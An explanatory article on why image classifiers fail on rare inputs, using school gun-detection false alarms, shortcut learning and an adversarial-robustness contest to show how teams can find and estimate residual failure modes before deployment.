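# Finding the rare failures of image classifiers before deployment

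## What a long-tail failure is

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and gives it a label, such as "cat" or "collapsed lung". Today's classifiers learn from examples, and they can be right almost every time on pictures much like those examples. A long-tail failure is a mistake that a classifier makes repeatedly on one kind of picture that is so rare that ordinary tests hardly ever include it. The "long tail" is the many kinds of input that are each rare but together make up a noticeable share of what the classifier receives. Much of the vocabulary comes from self-driving cars and a good deal of the evidence from medicine, but a simpler example is enough for most purposes: a classifier that labels each frame from a school's security cameras as showing a gun or not.

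### From pixels to a yes or no

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three whole numbers between 0 and 255 for red, green and blue (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026, *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*). An 800 by 600 pixel picture of a cat is therefore a list of 1.44 million numbers. If the camera moves a little, all the pixels change, even though the cat is the same. There is no obvious way to write rules that turn such a list into the word "cat".

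So engineers have the program learn from images that they collect and label. A training procedure adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, until its output agrees with the labels as closely as possible. The procedure measures disagreement with a quantity called the loss, averaged over all the training examples. A kind of picture that makes up one training example in 100,000 barely changes this average unless the classifier gets it very badly wrong, so getting it right does little to lower the loss.

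A classifier outputs a score, which for a yes-or-no classifier can be a single number between 0 and 1. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the classifier answers yes. *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from Google's machine-learning course, gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email 0.99 and another 0.51. Both go to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but only the first does if it is 0.95.

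A yes-or-no classifier can wrongly answer yes (a false positive) or wrongly answer no (a false negative). Even professionals mix these terms up, and Google's *AI Outside In* suggests "false alarms" and "missed targets" instead. Raising the score threshold for a yes generally gives fewer false alarms and more missed targets, and lowering it does the reverse. Moving the threshold doesn't change the order of the scores, so if a pistol detector scores an umbrella in good light higher than a pistol in bad light, no threshold gets both right.

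Engineers measure how good the classifier is by testing it on labelled images held back from training. CIFAR-10, a standard teaching dataset, has 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Li and colleagues recommend also setting aside a validation set for making design choices, so that engineers use the test set only once, at the end. If engineers tune the classifier on the test images, they no longer know how well it will do on new ones.

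Even a carefully guarded test set can miss conditions the classifier will face in use, because engineers almost always draw it at random from the same collection as the training images, as Lohn (2020) points out in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*. If nobody photographed the school in snow, the test set has no snow either. The test score measures how well the classifier does on that collection, but the school cares about how well it does on the deployment distribution, meaning how often each kind of image occurs where the classifier is used. The collection can differ from the deployment distribution without any sign of it in the test score.

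### What "edge case" runs together

Engineers tend to call the resulting surprises edge cases, but the term is too broad. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), a survey, reports one distinction, in which an edge case involves one extreme parameter and a corner case involves a rare combination of normal ones. The survey covers both together because the literature uses the words interchangeably. Koopman, an engineer with about thirty years in self-driving-car safety, draws more useful distinctions in the 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, based on how a situation relates to the training data.

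If the training images were dots on a chart, dry roads would form one cluster and wet roads another, and a frozen road would lie far from both. The car has no basis for responding to ice because nothing in its training data resembles it. The frozen road is the clearest kind of out-of-distribution input, an image of a type that the process behind the training data would not produce.

A damp road, after the rain has stopped but before the surface dries, falls between the clusters. Koopman also counts this as out-of-distribution, but it is worth treating separately because people who collected data on both dry and wet roads could easily believe they had covered it. The classifier may arbitrarily treat a damp road as dry or wet. A school with plenty of daytime and floodlit night footage could have the same problem at dusk.

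Other legitimate cases are missing from the training data because they were too rare to collect. Koopman compares them to the Powerball grand prize, which has odds of about 1 in 292 million. Someone who studied a million tickets would probably never see a grand prize, and might conclude that there isn't one. Gaps are likely even at milder odds. If some kind of image makes up one frame in a million, and engineers draw a million training frames independently at random, there is a 37 per cent chance that the training set has no example of it. If it does have any, it will usually have one or two. More footage from the same cameras would eventually fill this kind of gap, but it would never include a frozen road if the cameras only run in summer.

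Koopman particularly emphasizes a fourth kind, the new combination of ordinary things. For example, if a person is resting a hand on a stop sign's pole that is fixed in the ground, a car should stop and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign around. Any good training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may not contain enough examples of both arrangements for a classifier to learn the difference.

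There is good experimental evidence that classifiers have trouble with new combinations of familiar properties. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained networks on simple images with two labelled properties, such as the colour and identity of a digit. Each property had three values, and the networks saw six of the nine possible combinations in training. They were close to perfect on those six, but recognition of the digit fell by around 78 per cent on the other three. Some properties were much less affected, such as orientation in one dataset, where the drop was 3 per cent. In a harder version with only three combinations in training, drops of 60 to 80 per cent remained even with four times as many images of those combinations. Showing the networks more combinations helped a lot. Large pretrained networks did better on the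 unseen combinations, but still imperfectly. The images were simple and the networks were mostly trained from scratch, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for a real product.

Results on photographs are less dramatic but point the same way. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds that were more or less related to the object. Accuracy fell for all 35 models tested, by roughly 9 to 19 percentage points from the most closely related pairings to the least. When the object was erased and only the scenery left, six representative models still named the missing object 13.3 per cent of the time on average, so they were evidently relying partly on the scenery. The study only partly controlled for artefacts from the pasting, and on a minority of backgrounds accuracy rose as object and background became less related,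 which the researchers could not explain.

The training data covers all four kinds thinly or not at all. Koopman defines an edge case as whatever the training data under-represents, however common it may be in the world. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) expresses the same idea mathematically, defining a corner case as an image and label whose probability under the training data is close to zero. It separates new objects, which usually affect part of the image, from changed conditions such as fog, which affect all of it. Human intuition about what is odd is a poor guide to what a classifier has learned. The paper's best argument for this is that an earlier scheme, based on situations that people find difficult, lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, yet some commercial self-driving systems operate only in traffic jams.

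Koopman goes further and says that, unless the equipment is defective, any mistake by a self-driving car shows by definition that it met an edge case. That seems too strong, because no mistake could count against the claim, and classifiers don't fail only on kinds of pictures with too few training examples. Wrong labels can also make them fail on a kind of picture that is common in the training set. For practical work, a term that describes the errors without assuming their cause is better.

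### One wrong answer and a failure mode

That term is failure mode: a describable kind of input on which the classifier errs far more often than usual. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, give a definition precise enough to use. Take all the images with one true label, say "gun", and pick a property that some of them share, say "held at hip level in poor light". The images with the property form a slice. The classifier has a systematic failure if

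error rate (label, with the property) ≫ error rate (same label, without the property).

The sign ≫ means "much greater than", and researchers choose how much greater. In their chest X-ray experiments, Liu and colleagues required an accuracy gap of at least 10 per cent. They also deliberately produced failures by making a property misleading, making it rare, or flipping 30 per cent of the labels in one group. Flipping labels can cause failures even in a group that isn't rare in the training data.

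A single wrong answer does not establish a failure mode. Suppose a classifier normally misses 2 per cent of guns, but misses two out of five held at the hip in poor light. If misses were independent, chance alone would produce two or more in five about four times in a thousand. That is strong evidence if this was the only slice anyone checked, but an engineer who has checked a thousand slices of five images each should expect about four to look this bad by chance.

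The standard example comes from medicine. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) describes a well-known chest X-ray model that was substantially worse at recognising a collapsed lung when the picture showed no chest drain. A chest drain is the common treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model did worst on the patients who most needed the diagnosis. The drain was probably a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues named the general problem, in which a single label covers subsets that nobody has recognised. They measured performance differences of up to 20 per cent on clinically important subsets.

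Those models are old, but failures still cluster this way. *ClinEdge* (2026) is a benchmark of difficult real patient cases. Clinicians analyzed every failing response from leading general-purpose models, which answer in words rather than with a yes or no. Their written analyses fell into 18 failure modes, each of which appeared in more than one evaluation. In one, the model describes the conspicuous findings in an image but omits the decisive ones.

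### Why one in a million is not rare enough

How much rare errors matter depends on how many images the classifier sees. Consider a hypothetical school system with 9,500 cameras, each sending the classifier one frame a second, or about 821 million frames a day in total. Even if the classifier raises only one false alarm per million frames, it raises about 821 a day, or one every 105 seconds.

The number of cameras is invented, but the scale is realistic. Baltimore County's school district connected gun-detection software to more than 7,000 existing cameras, according to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), an article prompted by a lawsuit over one of the software's alerts. Staff at the software company review alerts that pass a set threshold before the school sees them. Lohn made a similar calculation using aviation standards. A classifier that handles ten images a second would need an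 accuracy of 0.99999997 to fail only once in a thousand hours, the most lenient level in those standards.

Counting frames exaggerates the problem in one respect, because consecutive frames are nearly identical, so errors come in runs that a sensible system would merge into one alert. A single camera pointed at one misread object for fourteen minutes would produce all 821 false frames. This clustering is a reason to worry more about failure modes, since an average of one error per million frames is equally compatible with harmless scattered errors and with a classifier that is wrong every time a certain kind of object appears.

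The rarity of guns makes matters worse. Suppose, still hypothetically, that on one day a real gun is visible to one camera for one minute, which is 60 frames, and that the classifier catches 95 per cent of them. That gives 57 true alarms among 821 false ones, so about 94 per cent of the day's alarms are false. In general, if p is the share of frames that show a gun, t the share of those frames the classifier catches, and f the share of all other frames on which it raises a false alarm, then

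share of alarms that are true = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

When p is tiny, f must be tiny too. For even half of that day's alarms to be true, the classifier could raise at most one false alarm per 14 million frames. If a gun appears on one day a year, as it did on that day, the classifier will raise 57 true alarms and roughly 300,000 false ones over the year.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, hides this. On the day with the gun, the classifier makes 824 errors in 821 million frames, so it is about 99.9999 per cent accurate. A program that always answers no is useless, but it scores higher because it makes only 60 errors. This is why textbooks such as DS100's *From Probabilities to Classification* warn against judging a model by accuracy alone when one class is rare, and count each type of error separately. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more guns, starting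 with those that already score low, perhaps the ones held at the hip in poor light.

The alternative is to find the failure modes and fix them before the cameras go live. The team begins by defining the task, including whether a toy gun counts. It builds a test set that includes rare cases, and searches unlabelled footage for images the classifier probably gets wrong. It groups the errors by what they have in common, asks people to look for failures that the samples missed, and tests the classifier on generated and edited pictures. Then it fixes the failures it has found. Finally, it estimates the residual failure rate, which is the chance that the next image in use triggers a failure that nobody has found and fixed.

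## How two-class classifiers fail in ways their makers did not expect

A gun detector has only two labels, but they cover very unequal ranges of objects. Guns come in many makes and models, but a determined team could photograph most of them. According to TechSpot, ZeroEyes, a company that sells gun detection to schools, trained its software on images of more than 100 types of firearm. The "not a gun" label covers everything else that could ever appear in front of a camera, including umbrellas, drumsticks, rolled-up posters and toys that haven't been invented yet. A training set can contain only a small fraction of these objects.

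### Everything that is not a gun

A gun classifier learns to separate guns from whichever non-guns its makers happened to collect. If those are mostly empty corridors and students with backpacks, the rule "something dark and narrow in a hand" may separate the two classes perfectly, and a more exact rule would hardly lower the loss. The test score will be excellent too, because the test set contains the same kinds of non-guns, but the classifier could still mistake a hairdryer in a student's hand for a gun.

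In *What Image Classifiers Can Do About Unknown Objects*, Warden describes a phone app for diagnosing plant diseases. The app worked well on leaves, but when someone pointed it at a computer keyboard, it reported a damaged crop. It had no way to answer "I don't know". Warden had seen similar mistakes at the company Jetpac, where people trying a demonstration phone would point it at their own faces and get "oxygen mask" or "seat belt". The classifier's training photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection that its makers had sorted into 1,000 categories for a competition. None of the categories was for people, but most of the photographs of masks and seat belts had faces in them.

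A yes-or-no gun detector has a correct label for a keyboard, "not a gun", but somebody still has to choose the examples for that class. Warden lists the problems with adding an "unknown" class to a classifier, and they apply equally to "not a gun". Engineers have to decide which of an almost limitless supply of images to include, how many of each kind, and how to handle things that closely resemble the class they care about. Lookalikes are especially difficult for a school, because thousands of training pictures of black phones held like pistols should reduce false alarms from phones but may also push the scores of some blurry pistols below the threshold.

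Warden mainly advises restricting which images reach the classifier. The plant app could first run a simpler classifier that checks for leaves and rejects images without them. A school can't restrict its images as much, since its cameras record whatever students carry.

Commercial gun detectors narrow the problem by locating objects before they make a yes-or-no decision. The Banner reported that Omnilert, whose software Baltimore County's schools use, has its system search each frame for people and the objects around them. Each decision then concerns one object instead of the whole picture, so ceilings and lockers mostly don't affect it. But a single frame can involve dozens of decisions. If 30 students in a corridor are each holding something, a detector that wrongly flags one object in 30 million will still raise about one false alarm per million such frames. Locating objects first also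 creates another way to miss a gun, because the software never makes a decision about a small, distant pistol if it doesn't pick it out as an object.

### A bag of chips at hip level

On October 20, 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice when Omnilert's software flagged him as possibly holding a gun. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and two school safety officials and a police department representative had reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. The principal didn't notice the cancellation and at 7:17 reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23. The students say eight officers ran toward them, several with guns drawn,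 and handcuffed and searched all four (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*).

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated and wrote, in passages quoted by The Banner, that the software had not detected "a single blue potato chip bag as a threat", as most headlines had said. The perceived threat came from the student's hand movement, including its position and angle, according to the inspector general. Allen was holding an unidentified item near the hip or pocket, and it stuck out slightly beyond the fingers at a slight angle. Matthews adds the object's reflective properties to the inspector general's list of triggers. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. Allen's own description, in ABC7's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* (2025), was "two hands and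 one finger out".

These accounts are compatible if the score came from a combination of hand, glint and angle that would each have been harmless alone. To find out how much each contributed, someone would have to rerun the software while changing one at a time. An engineer who believed the headlines would add chip bags to the test set, photograph them on tables and in backpacks, and might well see no errors. If the inspector general is right, the pictures to test are those of any small object protruding from a hand at hip level. One false alarm is a reason to test such pictures, though it doesn't establish that they are a failure mode.

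The inspector general also published figures on how often the software flags things that need no response. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 per cent of the objects the software initially flagged. Of the alerts that reached the school district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 per cent required notifying the police. If both percentages describe the same stream of alerts, then out of every 10,000 initial flags, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four required notifying the police.

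The students' lawyers cite the second figure as showing that more than 99 per cent of alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that this doesn't follow, because some of the alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Working out the false-alarm rate per frame would also require knowing how many frames the cameras recorded. The percentages are consistent with the earlier arithmetic about rare guns, but they don't include guns that the software missed.

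Allen is Black, and his family suspects that this affected the alert. The inspector general found no evidence of bias, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The Banner reports that this conclusion rested partly on the fact that the software doesn't consider race or gender and responds only to a moving object. That is weak evidence on its own, because a classifier that never receives a person's race as an input can still make more mistakes on dark hands in poor light if its training set had few such images. Comparing false-alarm rates for different skin tones under the same conditions would test for this.

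Omnilert expressed regret about the incident but told CNN that "the process functioned as intended", because the company designed the software to pass possible threats to people for rapid checking. The four students sued on November 17, 2026. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, the school board, and school and police officials, according to *Omnilert Litigation*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students. The students want damages and a court order to stop the county and its schools from using the software until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. They say that Omnilert's reviewers looked at the image and missed the error. They also allege, as Matthews reports, that the software gave a 90 per cent probability that a gun was present. If so, a slightly higher threshold would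 not have prevented the alert.

### A clarinet held like a rifle

Seven weeks later, on December 9, ZeroEyes's software flagged a student at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The alert described a man in camouflage pointing a suspected weapon down a hallway, held like a shouldered rifle. The school locked down, and a police officer searched the classrooms. The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) reports that the "man" was a student with a clarinet, who was hiding with other students in the band room. He had dressed as a military character from a Christmas film for a themed school day. According to the police report obtained by the local television station WKMG News 6 for *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet*, he was also wearing a tactical vest. The student told police he hadn't realised how he was holding the clarinet.

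ZeroEyes co-founder Sam Alaimo told The Washington Post, "We don't think we made an ..." and said it was better to send police than not to. The superintendent told a parent that the system had worked as intended, and the principal asked families to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon. ZeroEyes staff review alerts before sending them, so at least one person had presumably looked at the picture and approved the alert.

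Alaimo's defence makes some sense if the product's job is to find people who look as if they are about to shoot, but less if the label is "gun", since a clarinet is not a gun. A company that counts this alert as a success will leave it out of its list of errors, and its engineers won't look for other instruments that trigger alerts. The case also fits Koopman's idea of a new combination of ordinary things. A good training set could easily include clarinets, camouflage and people pointing long objects, but no picture of a child in camouflage pointing a clarinet.

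Both incidents were false alarms, which tend to become public because police turn up. A missed gun usually goes unnoticed unless someone fires it. On January 22, 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, and then killed himself. The school used Omnilert's software, which raised no alarm before the shooting. Antonyous Henin, a student the gunman wounded, sued the company on May 1, 2026, according to WTVF's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*. He alleges that its system failed to detect the handgun, but no court has established this.

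The school district says the software raised no alert because the gunman was too far from the cameras. In a statement to WPLN News for *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, Omnilert denies any malfunction. Omnilert says its software ran on only about a quarter of the school's cameras, the one in the cafeteria was pointing at another part of the room, and the gun was, as far as the company knows, hidden until the shooting. The same camera later raised an alert when police officers drew their weapons. If the company is right, the classifier never received a picture of the gun, and testing it on images would not have helped. If the gun was in view but too small to recognise, engineers could have measured the miss rate beforehand on a slice of images showing handguns at a distance.

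### Birds and bicycles

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, researchers from Google Brain and OpenAI proposed a contest to build a classifier that never makes a confident mistake (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018). The task is to tell apart pictures of birds and bicycles. Nearly anyone can do this, so, unlike in school incidents, there would be almost no room to argue about who or what made a mistake.

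*Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) proposes a contest in which defenders would submit classifiers and attackers would try to break them with pictures. Earlier research had mostly limited attackers to tiny changes to the pixels of an existing image, so that everyone could assume the correct label stayed the same. In this contest, attackers could submit any picture that showed a bird or a bicycle. The paper suggests taking new photographs, making collages, rendering 3D models or using an image generator. Attackers would also get each classifier's code and weights, so they could design pictures to fool it.

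The organisers made the pictures as easy to classify as possible. At least three people would check each picture, and it would count only if all of them were certain of the answer. The bird or bicycle had to fill at least half of the image, with no part cropped or hidden, and it had to look real, not like a toy or a painting. The organisers also excluded pictures of a bird riding a bicycle.

A classifier could answer "bird" or "bicycle", or it could abstain, which in practice would usually pass the picture to a person or a fallback. Defenders could let their classifiers abstain on every picture the attackers sent. To stop a program that always abstains from winning, the organisers also set a requirement for a private set of ordinary bird and bicycle pictures. The paper states this requirement in three ways. In the main text it is 80 per cent accuracy, in one appendix it is abstention on at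 most 20 per cent of the pictures, and in another it is perfect accuracy on 80 per cent of them. A classifier that answered every time and got one picture in five wrong would meet the first version, though the organisers are unlikely to have intended this. The sensible reading is that a classifier could abstain on the hardest fifth and had to get the rest right.

A single confident error on a valid picture would break a defence, even if the classifier were right on millions of others. Average accuracy is the wrong measure when someone is looking for mistakes on purpose, because an attacker who has found one picture that works can use it again and again. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize money.

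This standard is too strict for some purposes. An attacker with access to the weights can construct pictures that no camera would take, and a school that wants to know how many false alarms to expect next month needs frequencies, which the contest did not measure. In other ways the contest was much more lenient than conditions in a school corridor. Both classes were bounded, so nobody could submit a picture of a keyboard. No objects were half-hidden, and classifiers could abstain on difficult pictures without penalty.

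A warm-up with three fixed attacks preceded the main contest. The spatial attack tried many small rotations and shifts of a picture to find one that caused an error. The other two altered pixels. SPSA estimated which slight changes to the pixels would most affect the classifier's output, and the boundary attack moved along the border between the two answers to find a wrongly classified picture close to the original. The project's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, also lists scores on unaltered pictures and on "common corruptions", everyday kinds of damage such as blur. All the scores measure accuracy at 80 per cent coverage, which leaves out the fifth of the pictures on which the classifier was least confident.

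| Classifier | Unaltered | Common corruptions | Spatial | SPSA | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network trained on extra bird and bicycle pictures (October 2018) | 98.8% | 74.6% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Standard network trained on ImageNet (September 2018) | 100% | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADESv2 (January 2019) | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN (December 2019) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

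The two standard networks classified unaltered pictures almost perfectly but were nearly always wrong under the pixel attacks. Rotating and shifting the pictures alone cut one network's score to 49.5 per cent, about the same as guessing. Fifteen months after the launch, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a classifier that scored 100 per cent in every column.

That result is less impressive than it looks, because Qin and Uesato knew the attacks in advance. Brown and colleagues had warned that fixed attacks would invite defences that work only against those attacks, and they built one as a demonstration. It adds a little random noise to each picture and reports only the winning label. The noise keeps moving the border that the boundary attack follows, and without scores SPSA can't measure which changes help. Both pixel attacks fail completely, although the underlying classifier is no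 better at recognising birds. The later entries may well be more robust than this defence, but only the open contest could have shown how much more.

That contest almost certainly never began. According to the project's page, the organisers were still checking the submission and preparing the launch in November 2025, nearly six years after the perfect score. No classifier has therefore faced the 90-day test, and the contest provides no evidence on whether a classifier can avoid all confident mistakes.

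### Rules that fit by accident

The standard networks' collapse under slight changes suggests that they had learned something other than what people mean by "bird" and "bicycle". Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a simple example of how that can happen in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared in one pair of opposite corners and the moons in the other pair. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers swapped the positions, the network classified the pictures by position and ignored the shapes.

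Location was a shortcut that nothing in the training data penalised. A classifier can learn a shortcut even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. Suppose a gun detector's training set has equal numbers of guns and other held objects, and that people are aiming 95 per cent of the guns but only 2 per cent of the other objects. A rule that used only the pose would be right 96.5 per cent of the time, and 98 per cent of the objects held in an aiming pose would be guns. In a school where one held object in a million is a gun, and people aim the same percentages of guns and other objects, only about one in 21,000 objects held in an aiming pose would be a gun.

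Warden similarly points out that a classifier trained on plenty of penguins will keep reporting them in the Amazon, where every sighting is presumably false. It is unknown whether the two companies' detectors rely on pose. The inspector general's account of Kenwood and the clarinet in Oviedo both fit that explanation, but people looking at an image after the event could easily find a pose that seems suspicious. It is also reasonable for a detector to use pose as part of the evidence, but this becomes a problem when pose can outweigh the evidence from the object itself.

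Large pretrained models should be less vulnerable to this. Before engineers adapt them to a task, the models learn from far bigger and more varied collections, which break more of the accidental patterns. The warm-up scores are consistent with this, since the network trained on ImageNet held up much better against blur and rotation than the one trained on a narrower set. But shortcuts have not disappeared, as Bersch and colleagues showed in 2026 with their erased-object test.

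### Equally good on the test, different in use

In the stars-and-moons experiment, "go by shape" and "go by corner" fit the training data equally well, so something unrelated to the task may decide which rule the classifier learns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that chance alone can make a difference. The researchers trained sets of networks identically except for the random numbers used in training, such as those that set the initial weights. The networks in a set scored nearly the same on ordinary test images, but their scores differed much more on harder tests, such as damaged photographs or retinal scans from a type of camera missing from the training data. The researchers called the problem underspecification because the training data and the test score together don't specify which of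 many possible classifiers the engineers will get.

Engineers don't notice these failures because they barely change a test score. Two gun detectors might agree on everything except one kind of frame, which makes up one frame in 10,000 and which one detector always gets right and the other always gets wrong. On a test set of 10,000 frames, their scores would differ by one answer on average. In the hypothetical school system with 821 million frames a day, the worse detector would make about 82,000 more errors daily.

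If a team finds a detector's weak spots and then retrains it from scratch on the same images, the new version may have somewhat different weak spots, so the team has to test the version it will install. The 2020 experiments predate today's large pretrained models, so it is less clear how far this applies to them. Engineers often adapt a single pretrained network for many products, and those products probably agree with each other more than separately trained networks do. They might then make the same mistakes, in which case comparing them would be a poor way to find errors.

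### An elephant in the living room

A familiar object in unfamiliar surroundings can also cause errors, including errors about other objects. Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room* describes a 2018 experiment in which Amir Rosenfeld, Richard Zemel and John Tsotsos gave an object detector a picture of a man playing a video game on a chair in a living room. The detector correctly found the person, the chair, a couch, a television and some books. The researchers then pasted an elephant into the picture. In some trials the detector labelled the chair a couch, and in others it no longer found the row of books, even when the elephant was nowhere near them. It sometimes labelled the elephant correctly, sometimes labelled it a sheep and sometimes missed it.

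The researchers' explanation is an informed guess. The detector passed information through its layers in one direction, and by the last layers, features from anywhere in the picture could affect the answer about any part of it. The detector could not look again at something confusing, as people do. Elephants are rare in living rooms, and a pasted image may have odd edges that cause some of the errors. But the experiment shows that a detector can fail on an ordinary chair because of something else in the room, and a tester who photographs each object separately would never discover this.

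Surroundings still affect newer models, including all those Bersch and colleagues tested. In Oviedo, the camouflage and tactical vest may have raised the clarinet's score. A test with the same student in a T-shirt would be an easy way to find out.

### Confident where it has seen nothing

One might hope that a classifier would at least give a middling score to a picture unlike anything in its training set. Often it doesn't, and the reason lies partly in how it computes the score. Many yes-or-no classifiers add up the evidence for "yes" into a single number, z, which can be as large or as negative as you like, and convert it into a score between 0 and 1:

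score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose typical guns in the training set have a z of about 3, for a score of 0.95, and much of that z comes from a dark, straight edge next to a hand. Some other object with a longer, darker edge might reach a z of 10, for a score of 0.99995. It would score higher than nearly all the real guns, even though the training set contained nothing like it, because the formula measures how far a picture lies on the "yes" side of the border and has no term for how far it is from every training example.

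Brown and colleagues noted in 2018 that classifiers often report high confidence on blatant errors, and concluded that trusting a system only when it is very certain would not be enough protection. The 90 per cent score that the students allege at Kenwood would be a recent example, if they can prove it. An input that nobody thought to test, and on which a classifier is confident and wrong, is called an unknown unknown. Abstaining when the score is uncertain does not catch such inputs. If a school had its detector pass every frame that scores between 0.3 and 0.9 to a person, a harmless object that scores 0.99995 would still be treated as a gun without review, and nobody would be shown a real gun that scores 0.01.

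## Why the failures cannot be listed in advance

No team can list everything that might confuse a detector. Ordinary conditions combine in too many ways, and many failures may be so rare that they never appear in the footage a team can label. Teams should still start a list and test every item on it, because a detector may be confident and wrong about things nobody tested.

### Ten factors, ten million combinations

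Suppose the team chooses ten factors: light, weather, camera angle, distance, background, crowding, pose, clothing, grip and the object in the hand. If each factor has only five values, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. A test set of 100,000 images can cover at most about 1 per cent of them, even if every image shows a different one. An eleventh factor with five values cuts that to about 0.2 per cent.

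*Deep Nets* (2018), an opinion piece about computer vision, gives a much larger count. A graphics program can draw a single object from 13 parameters, such as camera position and lighting, and with 1,000 values for each it could produce 10³⁹ different images. A person could not tell most of these images apart, so counting five coarse values per parameter is fairer.

Even the coarse count may overstate the difficulty, because a failure rarely depends on all ten factors. For example, a detector might fail on shiny objects held at the hip in poor light, whatever the weather. The grid contains 15,000 such sets of three values, and if all values were equally common, 100,000 random images would include each set about 800 times. Each set of six values would still appear about six times on average.

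People have had much the same argument about self-driving cars. The forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* describes a hypothetical car with 100 subsystems, any six of which can interact to cause a problem, and counts 100⁶, or a trillion, possible interactions. Counting each set of six different subsystems only once gives about 1.2 billion, which is still far too many to check. One commenter replied that a large number of possible failures doesn't make them likely, and that real cars make simpler mistakes, such as taking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one.

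The count matters more when some of the values are rare. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026), a paper on searching for failures in safety-critical systems, describes a failure that requires two rare conditions at once. Their probabilities multiply, and the number of samples needed to see one failure grows at least as fast as the inverse of the product. If one held object in 1,000 is a musical instrument and one student in 1,000 is wearing camouflage, a tester would need about a million random pictures of students holding things to get one with both. This assumes the two are independent, but they often aren't. In a band room on a dress-up day, for example, the combination is far more likely than the product of the two probabilities.

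The list of factors is also open-ended. Before the clarinet alert in Oviedo, few engineers would have included fancy dress. The elephant experiment suggests that any other object in the room can be a factor. Objects can also be partly hidden, and a pistol divided into 20 patches, each either visible or covered, has about a million possible patterns. *Deep Nets* makes an exception for medical images because the layout of anatomy varies so little. But the list can stay open even there because treatment still varies, as shown by the chest X-ray model that did worse on patients without a chest drain.

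### Two detectors with the same failure rate

Instead of listing failures in advance, a team could label a large random sample of real footage and fix the failures it finds. How well this works depends on how the failures are distributed, which the team can't tell from the failure rate.

Let pᵢ be the probability that the next image triggers failure mode i. A sample of n independent images misses that mode with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. If the sample misses it, the mode stays in the detector and contributes pᵢ to the failure rate. If the team fixes every mode it sees, then adding up over all the modes gives

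expected residual failure rate = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

The modes don't have to be independent, because expected values add either way. *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (2026) uses the same step to calculate the expected number of requirements a tester has left unchecked.

Two hypothetical detectors both start with a failure rate of 1 per cent, but one has 10 failure modes and the other has 100,000. The team runs each on 10,000 images and then makes repairs.

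| | 10 modes, each 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 modes, each 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 10,000 images | about 100 | about 100 |
| Different modes among them | 10 | about 100 |
| Residual failure rate after repairs | 1 in 2.2 million | 0.999% |
| Images needed to halve the failure rate | about 700 | about 6.9 million |

On the hypothetical school system's 821 million daily frames, the ten-mode detector would now make about 370 errors and the other about 8.2 million. The team tested both equally and saw about the same number of failures. The only warning was that nearly every failure of the other detector was new, while the ten-mode detector's failures kept recurring. Ecologists use the same clue to estimate how many species they have yet to see, and *STADS* (2018) applies their methods, including Good–Turing estimation, to software testing.

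Real detectors probably fall in between. Suppose the 1 per cent consists of five equal parts: 2 modes that each affect 1 image in 1,000, 20 modes that each affect 1 in 10,000, and so on down to 20,000 modes that each affect 1 in 10 million. The residual rate is 0.65 per cent after 10,000 images, 0.45 per cent after 100,000, and 0.25 per cent after a million. Each further reduction of 0.2 percentage points takes ten times as many images as the one before.

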